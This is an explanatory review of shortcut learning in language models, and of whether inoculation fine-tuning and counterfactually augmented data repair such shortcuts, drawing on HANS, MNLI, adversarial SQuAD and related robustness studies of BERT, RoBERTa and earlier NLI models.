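# Inoculation fine-tuning and counterfactual data as repairs for learned shortcuts

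## What a learned shortcut is and how a repair is tested

A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from its training data and that predicts the right label for most of the training examples it applies to, but gives wrong answers where that pattern doesn't hold. For example, an image classifier may learn to detect cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to remove shortcuts from language models with small amounts of corrective training data. Some add examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Others have people edit existing examples until the correct label changes. Both methods usually raise accuracy on examples that resemble the added ones. Researchers disagree about whether this removes the shortcut or only teaches the model some exceptions to it.

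Ordinary testing cannot show whether a model has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures equally well by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Ordinary test data would not distinguish these rules, because it usually comes from randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts. Every regularity in the training part then recurs in the test part, and all three rules give the same high score. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, accuracy dropped to chance, which showed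 that the network had learned position. A test like this, on data from a different source or with different statistics than the training data, is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

### The word-overlap rule

Much of the work on corrective data uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. A common training set is MNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs from several genres of text that crowdworkers helped to write. A model can get a surprising number of these pairs right with a crude shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. The shortcut works for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him". It fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", because the hypothesis uses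 only words from the premise but reverses who paid whom. A correctly labelled example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as this second pair, is called a counterexample.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted how often MNLI supports the rule. Among the training pairs with complete overlap, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 have another label, so the rule is right about 89% of the time where it applies. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, but getting all 261 wrong lowers accuracy on the 392,702 training examples by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Training pushes against the rule even less than that figure suggests, because in 133 of the 261 counterexamples the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those correctly with a second shortcut (answer contradiction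 when only the premise contains a negation) and keep the first. Neither shortcut explains the remaining 128 pairs.

A later recount by Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found similar numbers, with 2,139 overlapping pairs labeled entailment and 241 under the other two labels. They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, on machine-written pairs selected so that every entailment example had complete overlap and no other example did. As training went on, accuracy on overlapping pairs whose true label was not entailment fell towards zero. This experiment gives more direct evidence than a count does that the balance of examples leads models to learn the rule.

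Complete overlap is rare, at about 0.6% of MNLI, but a looser version of the pattern covers many more examples. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched MNLI automatically for surface patterns that predict a label. When a pair shared more than half the words of the shorter sentence, entailment was the right answer 54% of the time, compared with a third by chance in the study's balanced sample. The pattern covered 39% of all entailment examples. *SEA-NLI* (2026) found the same weakness in a newer dataset, about Southeast Asian culture. It tested a baseline that uses only word overlap, assigning entailment to the highest values, contradiction to the middle and neutral to the lowest. The baseline reached a weighted F1 score (an average over the labels that combines precision and recall) of 57% on the raw data. Filtering lowered that to 40% on the hard portion.

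Such figures show that a shortcut is available in the data, but a given model may not use it. To test whether models do, Ravuru and Srivastava edited a pattern out of a sentence pair while keeping the true label, then measured how much the model's prediction changed. They tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a successor with more extensive pretraining. Both models depended on the overlap, and removing it lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Removing three patterns that predict contradiction changed BERT's predictions but barely changed RoBERTa's, although both models had trained on the same sentence pairs.

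### HANS, a test for three versions of the rule

Researchers more often detect a shortcut with a challenge set, a test set designed to make a model fail if it relies on a particular shortcut or lacks a particular skill. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS to test for the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, which they call heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic restricts this to complete grammatical units, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". In MNLI, examples that support the narrower rules outnumber those that contradict them by even larger ratios, 1,274 to 72 for subsequences and 1,004 to 58 for constituents.

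HANS has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each of the 30 templates yielded 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. The designers chose words that keep the sentences plausible when the roles are reversed, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" as implausible without using grammar. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear in these sentences.

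The test covered four models, each trained only on MNLI. The decomposable attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads a sentence as a sequence, SPINN works from a parse tree, and BERT was then among the best models on MNLI. All four scored 93% or more on the half of HANS where the heuristics give the right answer. The table gives their accuracy on MNLI and on the half of HANS where the heuristics fail.

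| Model | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Nine of the twelve scores on HANS are below 10%, whereas guessing would give 50%. A model that follows the heuristics would make errors this lopsided. Accuracy also varies within a heuristic. BERT got 39% of the lexical overlap cases with conjunctions right but 0% of the passive ones, the type in the doctor and actor example. People also find the sentences somewhat hard, with crowdworkers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone does not explain the models' lopsided errors.

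An overall HANS score can hide all this, because a model that always answers entailment gets 50%. Ravuru and Srivastava, who trained both models afresh on MNLI, report about 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa evidently relies on the heuristics less, though it still fails often. A model can also make the opposite mistake and learn to answer non-entailment whenever the words overlap. It would then get 100% on the non-entailment half and zero on the entailment half, so any claim of a fix has to be supported by scores on both halves.

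### Two kinds of corrective data

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used challenge sets as the source of corrective data. In their method, the experimenter takes a model that has finished its normal training, trains it a little further on a small sample of a challenge set, and then tests it on the rest of that set and on the original test set. The name compares the model to a patient and the sample to a small dose of a pathogen. Liu and colleagues meant the procedure mainly as a way to find out why a challenge set is hard, but it is also the simplest repair.

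The other method, counterfactually augmented data (CAD), starts from ordinary data and pairs the unedited originals, called seed examples, with minimal edits that change the label. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to revise film reviews and NLI pairs so that a different label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one NLI pair, the premise describes a woman crouching on a river bank and washing dishes. The hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" is neutral, but deleting "while camping" makes it an entailment.

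The methods differ mainly in what someone has to know beforehand. Inoculation requires that somebody has noticed the shortcut and found or built more cases where it fails, whereas an editor writing CAD only has to understand the task. Words the editor leaves unchanged appear under both labels, so a model can't use them to tell the two versions apart, even if nobody suspected those words of being a shortcut. CAD could therefore correct shortcuts that nobody has named or built a challenge set for. Whether it does depends on what editors change, which no designer fully controls.

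### Tests that separate a repair from a patch

From here on, a repair means a fix that also works on forms of the shortcut's failure absent from the corrective data, and a patch means a fix that works only on cases resembling that data. The two give the same results on some tests, and some fixes fall between them, so it matters which tests an experiment ran.

The easiest test uses held-out cases from the same source, such as the part of the challenge set that the model was not trained on. A fix that fails this test has not worked even as a patch. Passing it means less than it seems to, because a challenge set can have shortcuts of its own. Liu and colleagues found this in a set meant to test numerical reasoning. About 35% of its examples had "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those were labeled neutral. Three simple rules that involved no arithmetic gave over 80% accuracy.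 A model that does well on held-out examples from such a set may have replaced one shortcut with another.

A test on the same shortcut in a new form is harder to pass, and it bears most directly on whether a change is a repair or a patch. The word-overlap rule fails on passives, sentences with subject and object swapped, relative clauses and conjunctions. If the corrective data contains only some of these constructions, the others can serve as the test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen retrained their models on MNLI plus HANS-like examples and withheld some of the templates for testing. They also tested the models on other researchers' comparative sentences about which of two animals is nastier. These sentences use different vocabulary and a construction that HANS lacks, but the word-overlap rule fails on them in the same way.

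Corrective data may also weaken or strengthen related shortcuts. A model that no longer relies on word overlap might still answer contradiction when the hypothesis contains "not", or neutral when the hypothesis is much longer than the premise. Ravuru and Srivastava found both shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa. In MNLI, a batch of counterexamples drawn mostly from the 133 pairs with a negated premise would fit the negation shortcut, and could strengthen it while the overlap score improved.

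All of these tests use examples that someone selected or built with a failure in mind. Naturally collected data from another domain instead contains shortcuts and valid evidence in whatever mixture people happen to produce. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews, with and without edits, and tested them on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Geirhos and colleagues say a good OOD test needs a clear shift away from the training data, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. As models improve, a test can stop meeting the last condition. A recent model's pass on an old test is therefore weak evidence that the corrective data helped, since the model might have passed without it.

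Tests of a repair should include the original test set because a repair can do more harm than good. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) studies a version of NLI where the premise is a table of facts. It reports that fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples raised accuracy on counterfactual tables but lowered it on the ordinary test sets. A model with these results has shifted towards the new data and would be worse for a user whose cases are mostly ordinary.

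A gain on any of these tests still needs to be compared with the gain from adding the same number of fresh, unedited examples from the original source, because more data of any sort tends to help. In the film review experiment, BERT trained on 1,700 original reviews classified 82.2% of the edited reviews correctly. Adding the 1,700 edited versions raised this to 95.1%, but training on 3,400 original reviews reached 86.1%, so about 4 of the 13 points would have come from extra reviews alone. The control matters most in experiments like this one, where the edits double a small training set, since adding a hundred ordinary pairs to MNLI's 392,702 would hardly change anything.

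Chance is another rival explanation. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI but ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS cases where the lexical overlap heuristic fails. A comparison of one corrected model with one uncorrected model could show a gap of that size even if the corrective data had no effect, so each condition needs several training runs.

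## Inoculation by fine-tuning and what its three outcomes show

A model can fail a challenge set because its training data contained too few of the relevant cases, or because it can't learn to handle them. The low score looks the same either way, but missing cases call for more varied data and an inability to learn calls for a different model. Liu and colleagues designed inoculation by fine-tuning to tell these two causes apart, and other researchers later took it up as a remedy. (It is a different technique from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which elicits a trait from a language model during training in order to suppress it afterwards.)

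### The procedure and its three outcomes

The experimenter trains a model on the original data and measures its accuracy on the original test set and the challenge test set. The difference between the two accuracies is the performance gap. Training then continues on a small sample of the challenge set alone, until accuracy on the original development set, which is original data held out for such decisions, has not improved for five passes through the sample. This stopping rule needs no further challenge examples and lets the experimenter see whether the model is forgetting its original task. The experimenter then runs both tests again.

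Liu and colleagues repeated this with samples of up to 1,000 examples. Each larger sample contained all the smaller ones, so a difference between two sample sizes could not come from drawing an entirely different set of examples. At each size they tried several learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, and reported the best score on the challenge set. This is a suitable way to diagnose whether the model can adapt under favorable settings. But it gives a somewhat optimistic estimate of how well fine-tuning works as a remedy, because they used the challenge scores to choose the learning rate.

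Three results are possible, apart from mixtures of them:

- **The gap closes.** The model keeps its original accuracy and does about as well on the challenge set. Liu and colleagues infer that the original training data lacked variety and that the model itself had no trouble with the cases.
- **Nothing changes.** They infer a weakness in the model, since it can't adapt even after seeing examples.
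- **Original accuracy falls**, whatever happens to the challenge score. They infer that the sample conflicts with the original data in some way. The labels may occur in different proportions, or one dataset may contain shortcuts that the other lacks.

The second inference is not certain, because more examples or another way of training might work even if 1,000 examples have no effect. The stopping rule could also contribute to the lack of effect, because it ends training when the original score stalls, even if the challenge score is still rising. A fall in accuracy on the original test doesn't by itself show that the corrective data did harm, because a model may lose points there when it gives up a shortcut that is usually right.

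### Results on six challenge sets

Five of the six sets came from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), a suite of automatically built tests. Liu and colleagues used them on ESIM and the decomposable attention model, both trained on MNLI.

The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. In SQuAD, a model answers a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a stretch of its text. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added to the end of the paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. For example, a model called BiDAF was asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean after a sentence was added about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Liu and colleagues used a version that adds the same sentences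 whichever model is being tested. In Jia and Liang's experiments, this version lowered BiDAF's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 75.5 to 45.7. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

| Challenge set | What is different about its examples | Performance gap after inoculation | Original performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% with 100 examples | Stays high |
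| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Little change | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | Quantities to compare | ESIM closes all of it with 100 examples, decomposable attention with 750 | Falls substantially |
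| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading last sentence | BiDAF closes over 60% with 400 examples | Falls by about 7% |

The 100 examples that nearly closed the word-overlap and negation gaps amount to less than 0.03% of MNLI. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that these two sets expose omissions in the training data that are easy to fix, but the model had very little to learn. Despite its name, the word-overlap set does not test the same rule as HANS. All its examples contain the same added four-word phrase, and a model could pass by learning to ignore it. The held-out examples contain the phrase too, so a high score on them doesn't show whether the model would handle a different irrelevant clause.

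Spelling errors gave the clearest case of no change. To test whether ESIM fails because it handles words as units and can't connect a misspelling to the intended word, Liu and colleagues built a version that also processes each word letter by letter. Fine-tuning didn't help that version either, and they concluded that the weakness goes beyond how ESIM represents words. The length mismatch result is less informative, at least for ESIM, which started only 2.5% below its original accuracy and so had little room to improve.

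On Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always comes last. A model can score higher by ignoring the end of the paragraph, but it would then score lower on ordinary paragraphs that have the answer at the end. Liu and colleagues think this likely explains their result, and Jia and Liang's retraining experiment had already suggested the same explanation. QANet, the other reading model Liu and colleagues tested, showed a similar pattern of gain and loss.

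Liu and colleagues left out another stress test, on antonyms, because every example in it has the label contradiction. Fine-tuning on such a sample would teach a model to always answer contradiction. This would raise the challenge score and lower the original score without showing much about how the model handles antonyms. The method therefore needs a challenge sample with reasonably balanced labels. A sample taken only from the half of HANS where the heuristics fail would also have just one label.

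### Passing a numerical test without arithmetic

In a typical numerical pair, the premise is "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags", and the hypothesis is that he has "less than 750 pounds". Comparing 350 with 750 shows that the premise entails the hypothesis. ESIM seemed to learn to compare numbers this way from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that implausible and looked for an easier way the model could have got the answers right.

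The three rules mentioned earlier depend only on where the phrases "more than" and "less than" appear. The set has 7,596 examples, divided equally among the three labels. If neither phrase appears, the rules predict contradiction, which is right for all 1,235 such examples. If the hypothesis has one of the phrases, they predict neutral, which is right for 2,532 of 2,664. In the other 3,697 examples, only the premise has one, and they predict entailment, which is right for 2,466. In total, the rules are right on 6,233 examples, or 82%. They would wrongly label the cement pair neutral, because its hypothesis contains "less than".

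ESIM's accuracy on MNLI is about 77%, so a model that followed the three rules and did no arithmetic would more than close the gap. The rules would also explain the drop in accuracy on the original data if, as seems likely, "more than" in an ordinary MNLI hypothesis does not reliably indicate a neutral pair. But the count shows only that ESIM could have used the rules, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the inoculated model did. A later experiment checked more directly by testing a model on numbers from ranges absent from its sample.

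Liu and colleagues conclude from this case that when a small dose of challenge examples closes the gap but lowers original accuracy, the challenge set probably tests one narrow aspect of the phenomenon it is named after. The fall in MNLI accuracy was a warning sign here, but another challenge set could contain shortcuts that don't conflict with the original data. A model that learned those shortcuts would close the gap without losing accuracy on the original data, and the experimenter would conclude that it had the skill and had only lacked examples.

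### From diagnosis to remedy

Within months, other researchers were using inoculation to improve models. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) generated eight challenge sets from templates. Six covered elementary logic, such as conditionals and counting, and two covered whether an inference still holds when a word is replaced by a more general or more specific one. For example, if all dogs danced, then all poodles danced, but it doesn't follow that all mammals did. The researchers gave each model between 50 and 3,000 examples.

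They called their variant lossless inoculation. For each dose, they trained several versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the version with the highest value of

(accuracy on the new set + accuracy on the original set) / 2.

A version that does well on the new examples but loses accuracy on the old task gets a low average, so this procedure tends to reject it. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) used the same rule to pick a model after fine-tuning on negation examples.

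Before inoculation, no model in Richardson and colleagues' study averaged above 48% on the logic sets. The results afterwards were as follows.

| Model | Logic sets, average | Word-replacement sets, average | Loss on MNLI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | 5.9 |
| Decomposable attention | 71.7% | 93.5% | 6.7 |

Fine-tuning on the same challenge data nearly closed the gap in BERT but clearly lowered the two older models' accuracy on the original data. The outcome therefore depends on both the model and the challenge set, and a finding about ESIM may not apply to BERT. Decomposable attention fails on comparatives because it ignores word order. It can't distinguish "John is taller than Gordon" from the reverse, and more examples of comparatives wouldn't change that.

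Richardson and colleagues recommend this as a general procedure of finding a weakness in a model, generating data that targets it and retraining. They took some care to avoid the problem found in the numerical set. A simple network that saw only the hypothesis scored 49% on the logic sets, and the test sentences for those sets used names of people and places absent from training. But the test sentences still came from the same templates as the training sentences, and they left open how far the learning would extend beyond those templates.

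By 2024, some work no longer clearly separated diagnosis from remedy. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) says inoculation both finds and mitigates a model's faults, and treats a drop in accuracy on the original data as a sign of overfitting to the new examples.

### Inoculation with altered tables

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* used a stronger model, the large version of RoBERTa, in its experiments with tables. One table lists the album *Breakfast in America* as released on 29 March 1979, which contradicts the hypothesis that it appeared at the end of that year. Changing March to December makes the table entail the hypothesis. A model that relies on remembered facts, or on the wording of the hypothesis, will tend to get the edited version wrong.

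Before inoculation, the model scored 44.0% on tables edited to flip the label. After fine-tuning on 300 altered examples, it scored 52.1%, but its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 74.9% to 67.3%. The first 100 examples produced most of both changes, bringing the scores to 50.4% and 69.7%. The study classifies this as a fall in original accuracy and suggests that the model exploits shortcuts in each dataset that don't work on the other. Even the improved score is weak, because every flipped example is either an entailment or a contradiction, and guessing between the two at random would score about 50%.

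A second experiment in the study altered the hypotheses instead of the tables. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.5% on flipped examples but fell to 67.2% on the ordinary test set. Much of that loss may come from the skewed labels that Liu and colleagues warned about, because the altered hypotheses included no neutral examples. Accuracy barely changed (68.9% to 68.4%) on the unedited versions of the altered pairs, which also include no neutral examples, so most of the loss probably came from the neutral pairs in the ordinary test set. A missing label can't explain the loss in the table experiment as easily, since accuracy on the unedited counterparts there fell from 72.0% to 65.6%.

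Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, continued this work on the same dataset. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on 500 examples of each of five kinds of edited hypothesis and tested each resulting model on all five kinds. Training on changed numbers raised accuracy on new examples of that kind from 67.2% to 85.4%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 72.7% to 62.1% and on paraphrases from 67.1% to 57.6%. Training on character errors barely improved accuracy on them (57.3% to 59.2%), much like the spelling result for ESIM, although RoBERTa is a far more capable model.

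When Gupta and colleagues mixed 500 examples of each kind into one sample, accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 72.6%. The model kept most of its gain on changed numbers, with 82.0% accuracy, and improved on negation from 46.9% to 66.1%. Whether original accuracy falls therefore depends partly on which examples the sample contains, and a fall after training on one kind doesn't show that the model can't do both tasks. But even with the mixture, accuracy on tables about topics absent from the training data dropped from 62.3% to 59.2%.

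### Choosing examples for question answering

Liu and colleagues drew their samples at random. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, asked whether better-chosen examples would help the model more and harm it less. They trained a small ELECTRA model, a relative of BERT, on SQuAD. To choose examples, they trained it further on Adversarial SQuAD for five passes and recorded how much its score on each example varied from pass to pass. They then inoculated the original SQuAD-trained model with the examples whose scores varied most, which they call ambiguous. For comparison, they also tried random samples, some drawn from all the examples and others only from paragraphs that contain a misleading sentence.

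They tested for the position shortcut by shuffling the sentences in each paragraph, so that the misleading one no longer always came last. They also tested on a different dataset, TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions. The table shows F1 scores for the best model from each method.

| Inoculation sample | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
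| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with a misleading sentence | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The ambiguous examples gave the highest scores on both adversarial sets, from a smaller sample. In these figures, Chen and Tanrikulu's method did slightly more damage than random sampling on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, although they claim it does less outside the adversarial sets. All three methods lowered the TriviaQA score, so none of them made the model better at question answering in general.

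The results on shuffled paragraphs support part of Liu and colleagues' explanation. Random inoculation gained 10.3 points when the misleading sentence came last but only 4.9 when its position varied, so about half of the gain seems to depend on position, and the rest must come from something else the model learned. With larger random samples, the score on shuffled paragraphs leveled off and then declined, as expected if the model was increasingly learning to ignore the last sentence. The ambiguous examples kept more of their gain, 7.0 of 12.4 points.

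These gains may all be too high. Chen and Tanrikulu report improvement on the full challenge set of 1,787 examples and don't mention removing the 500 or 700 they used for fine-tuning. If those examples stayed in the test, the model had already seen more than a quarter of the answers. The shuffled version comes from the same paragraphs and questions, so its scores would have the same problem.

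## The case that a few counterexamples repair the shortcut

Before BERT is trained on NLI, it is pretrained to predict missing words in a large amount of ordinary text. The hopeful view of corrective data is that pretraining already teaches the model most of the grammar it needs to tell who did what to whom. On this view, training on MNLI does little to make the model use that grammar, and adding a few counterexamples is enough to change this. If this is right, the model should also improve on kinds of sentences that the counterexamples don't contain. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction on HANS, the challenge set for the word-overlap rule.

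### Two explanations for BERT's failure

Min and colleagues considered two possible reasons why BERT fails on HANS after training on MNLI. The missed connection hypothesis is that BERT extracts the relevant grammatical information from a sentence but doesn't use it for inference, because few MNLI examples show that it matters. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that BERT didn't learn to extract all of that information during pretraining.

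The two hypotheses predict different results from training on examples of one construction. If BERT already has the grammatical information and has only failed to connect it to inference, a small number of examples should be enough, and accuracy should rise on other constructions too. If BERT lacks the information, it has to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, so it would need more examples, and training on one construction would do little for the others. Both hypotheses can be true, each for different parts of grammar.

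Earlier work had already found grammatical information inside BERT. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on the model, describes an experiment that recovered the grammatical links between words from BERT's internal representations. The survey also reports gaps, such as poor handling of negation. But information that a researcher can extract from a model may not affect its answers, so only a training experiment could test the missed connection hypothesis.

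### Swapping subjects and objects

Min and colleagues wrote a program that finds MNLI sentences with a subject and an object and swaps the two. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". In the most successful version, they replaced the original premise with the unchanged sentence, used the swapped one as the hypothesis, and labeled the pair neutral. The two sentences share all their words, apart from small changes in the verb's ending, so the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

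Nobody checked the results by hand. Some sentences were odd, such as "A lot of noise made the carriage", and some labels were wrong, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably also met the buyer.

They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 pairs and added each to MNLI, which they say has 297,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned BERT on the mixture, whereas inoculation by fine-tuning uses only the new examples. Because HANS scores vary so much between runs, they trained 15 models for each size of this set and 5 for each size of the alternatives. The baseline was the earlier 100 BERT models trained on MNLI alone. But they drew each set of examples only once, so the repeated runs don't show how much the results depend on which sentences the program picked.

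### Gains on constructions absent from the added pairs

With 1,215 added pairs, average accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the HANS cases where the lexical overlap heuristic fails. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table breaks the HANS result down by construction and includes the matching cases where the heuristic gives the right answer.

| Construction | Heuristic wrong, before | Heuristic wrong, after | Heuristic right, before | Heuristic right, after |
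|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object swap | 19% | 100% | no such cases | no such cases |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passives | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% |

The perfect score on swaps shows that what the model learned carried over to HANS's different vocabulary, but a patch could achieve that too. The relative clauses are a better test. One HANS pair has the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and the hypothesis "The banker called the tourists". The hypothesis isn't the premise with two nouns exchanged, so a model that had only learned to recognize swapped subjects and objects would have no basis for rejecting the pair. The gain therefore suggests that the model learned something more general about how word order affects meaning, which counts as at least a partial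 repair for relative clauses and prepositional phrases.

The last two columns of the table show that the model became somewhat more likely to answer non-entailment whenever the words overlap, but this can't explain the whole gain. On relative clauses, the model rejected 50 percentage points more of the invalid pairs and only 10 points more of the valid ones, so average accuracy across the two kinds of pairs rose from 66% to 86%.

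The content of the added examples mattered as well as their number. As a control, Min and colleagues added sentences with shuffled words and random labels, to test whether the model only needed a hint that word order can matter. Accuracy on the same cases was 26%, 19% and 35% at the three doses, which they count as no improvement over 28%. This result also makes it unlikely that the main gain came from a difference between the new training runs and the older baseline runs.

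Turning sentences into the passive helped much less than swapping, and so did keeping the original MNLI premise and swapping only the hypothesis. These pairs contradict the overlap rule less directly, because a passive hypothesis adds words such as "is" and "by", and an original premise often lacks some of the hypothesis's words. The swapped pairs may work partly because their two sentences share every word.

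The added pairs were few compared with all of MNLI but many compared with the counterexamples already there. By McCoy and colleagues' count, the rule is right for 89% of the fully overlapping pairs in MNLI. Adding 405 counterexamples would lower that to about 76%, and adding 1,215 would lower it to about 59%. With 101 added pairs, the model got only 53% of HANS's subject/object swaps right and 46% of the lexical overlap cases overall. Most of the improvement came between 101 and 405 pairs. Tripling the number to 1,215 raised overall accuracy on the lexical overlap cases only from 71% to 73%.

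### Passives and the other heuristics

The added data failed most clearly on passive sentences. The model should not infer "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers", but it rejected inferences of this kind only 13% of the time after the largest dose of added data and 29% after the middle dose. It also began to reject valid inferences from passives, and its accuracy on those fell from 100% to 67%. Average accuracy over valid and invalid passives dropped from about 50% to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

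Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not give BERT a strong representation of the passive, a case of representational inadequacy. Their results support this, since adding 1,215 passive pairs left accuracy on the invalid HANS passives at 1%. But those pairs had the passive sentence as the hypothesis, while HANS has it as the premise, so this was not quite direct training on the HANS cases.

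Another possible explanation is that the model learned a new shortcut from the swapped pairs, such as answering non-entailment when the two sentences have different subjects. That rule is right for every swapped pair but wrong for both kinds of passive pairs in HANS. It fails on the invalid example because "the senators" is the subject of both sentences. It also fails on valid pairs, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", because the subject changes even though the first sentence entails the second. Min and colleagues did not test for such a rule.

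Transfer to the other two HANS heuristics was weak. Accuracy rose from 5% to 23% on examples where the subsequence heuristic fails, and only from 13% to 18% on examples where the constituent heuristic fails. Much of the subsequence gain came from one construction, on which accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. In this construction, "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail "The managers heard the secretary".

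The repair was uneven across relative clauses. When the hypothesis consisted of consecutive words from the premise, as in "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", accuracy reached only 13%, compared with 83% for the relative clauses in the table. So the model did not start using everything it had learned about relative clauses in pretraining.

A lack of transfer doesn't prove that BERT lacks the information. Min and colleagues compare their results with other methods, including one that gives extra weight to difficult training examples. With that method, BERT reached 41% on the subsequence cases and 61% on the constituent cases. BERT can therefore learn to handle many of these sentences, but swapped subjects and objects evidently aren't the right examples to teach it.

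The losses on valid pairs also reduce the overall gain. Accuracy across all of HANS rose from 57% to 62%, or to 63% with 405 pairs. Training details alone can produce differences of that size between studies. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, note that published overall scores for the same size of BERT range from 50% to 62.5%, and their own version averaged 69% over 16 runs without any added examples. The overall score is therefore weak support for the hopeful view, which rests mainly on the pattern of gains across constructions.

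### Other evidence for unused knowledge

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguished what a model can represent from what it tends to use. They built 20 classification tasks in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule both fit the training data perfectly. In one task, every positive sentence had an irregular past-tense verb and was written in title case. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The researchers also trained models on unambiguous versions of the tasks to check that they could learn each rule by itself.

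They ran these tasks on RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words, and on the public base version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Most of the models could learn the grammatical rules when the data was unambiguous. But when the data fit both kinds of rule, all except the public version clearly favored the surface rules. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples to the surface rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched.

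On the irregular-verb task, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training examples. The test sentences used different templates and different irregular verbs, so the model could not have passed by memorizing either from training. This result is close to what the missed connection hypothesis predicts, and it suggests that more pretraining makes the same number of counterexamples more effective. But each task depended on one simple grammatical feature. Warstadt and colleagues expect inference to need more data because it combines grammar with word meaning and knowledge of the world.

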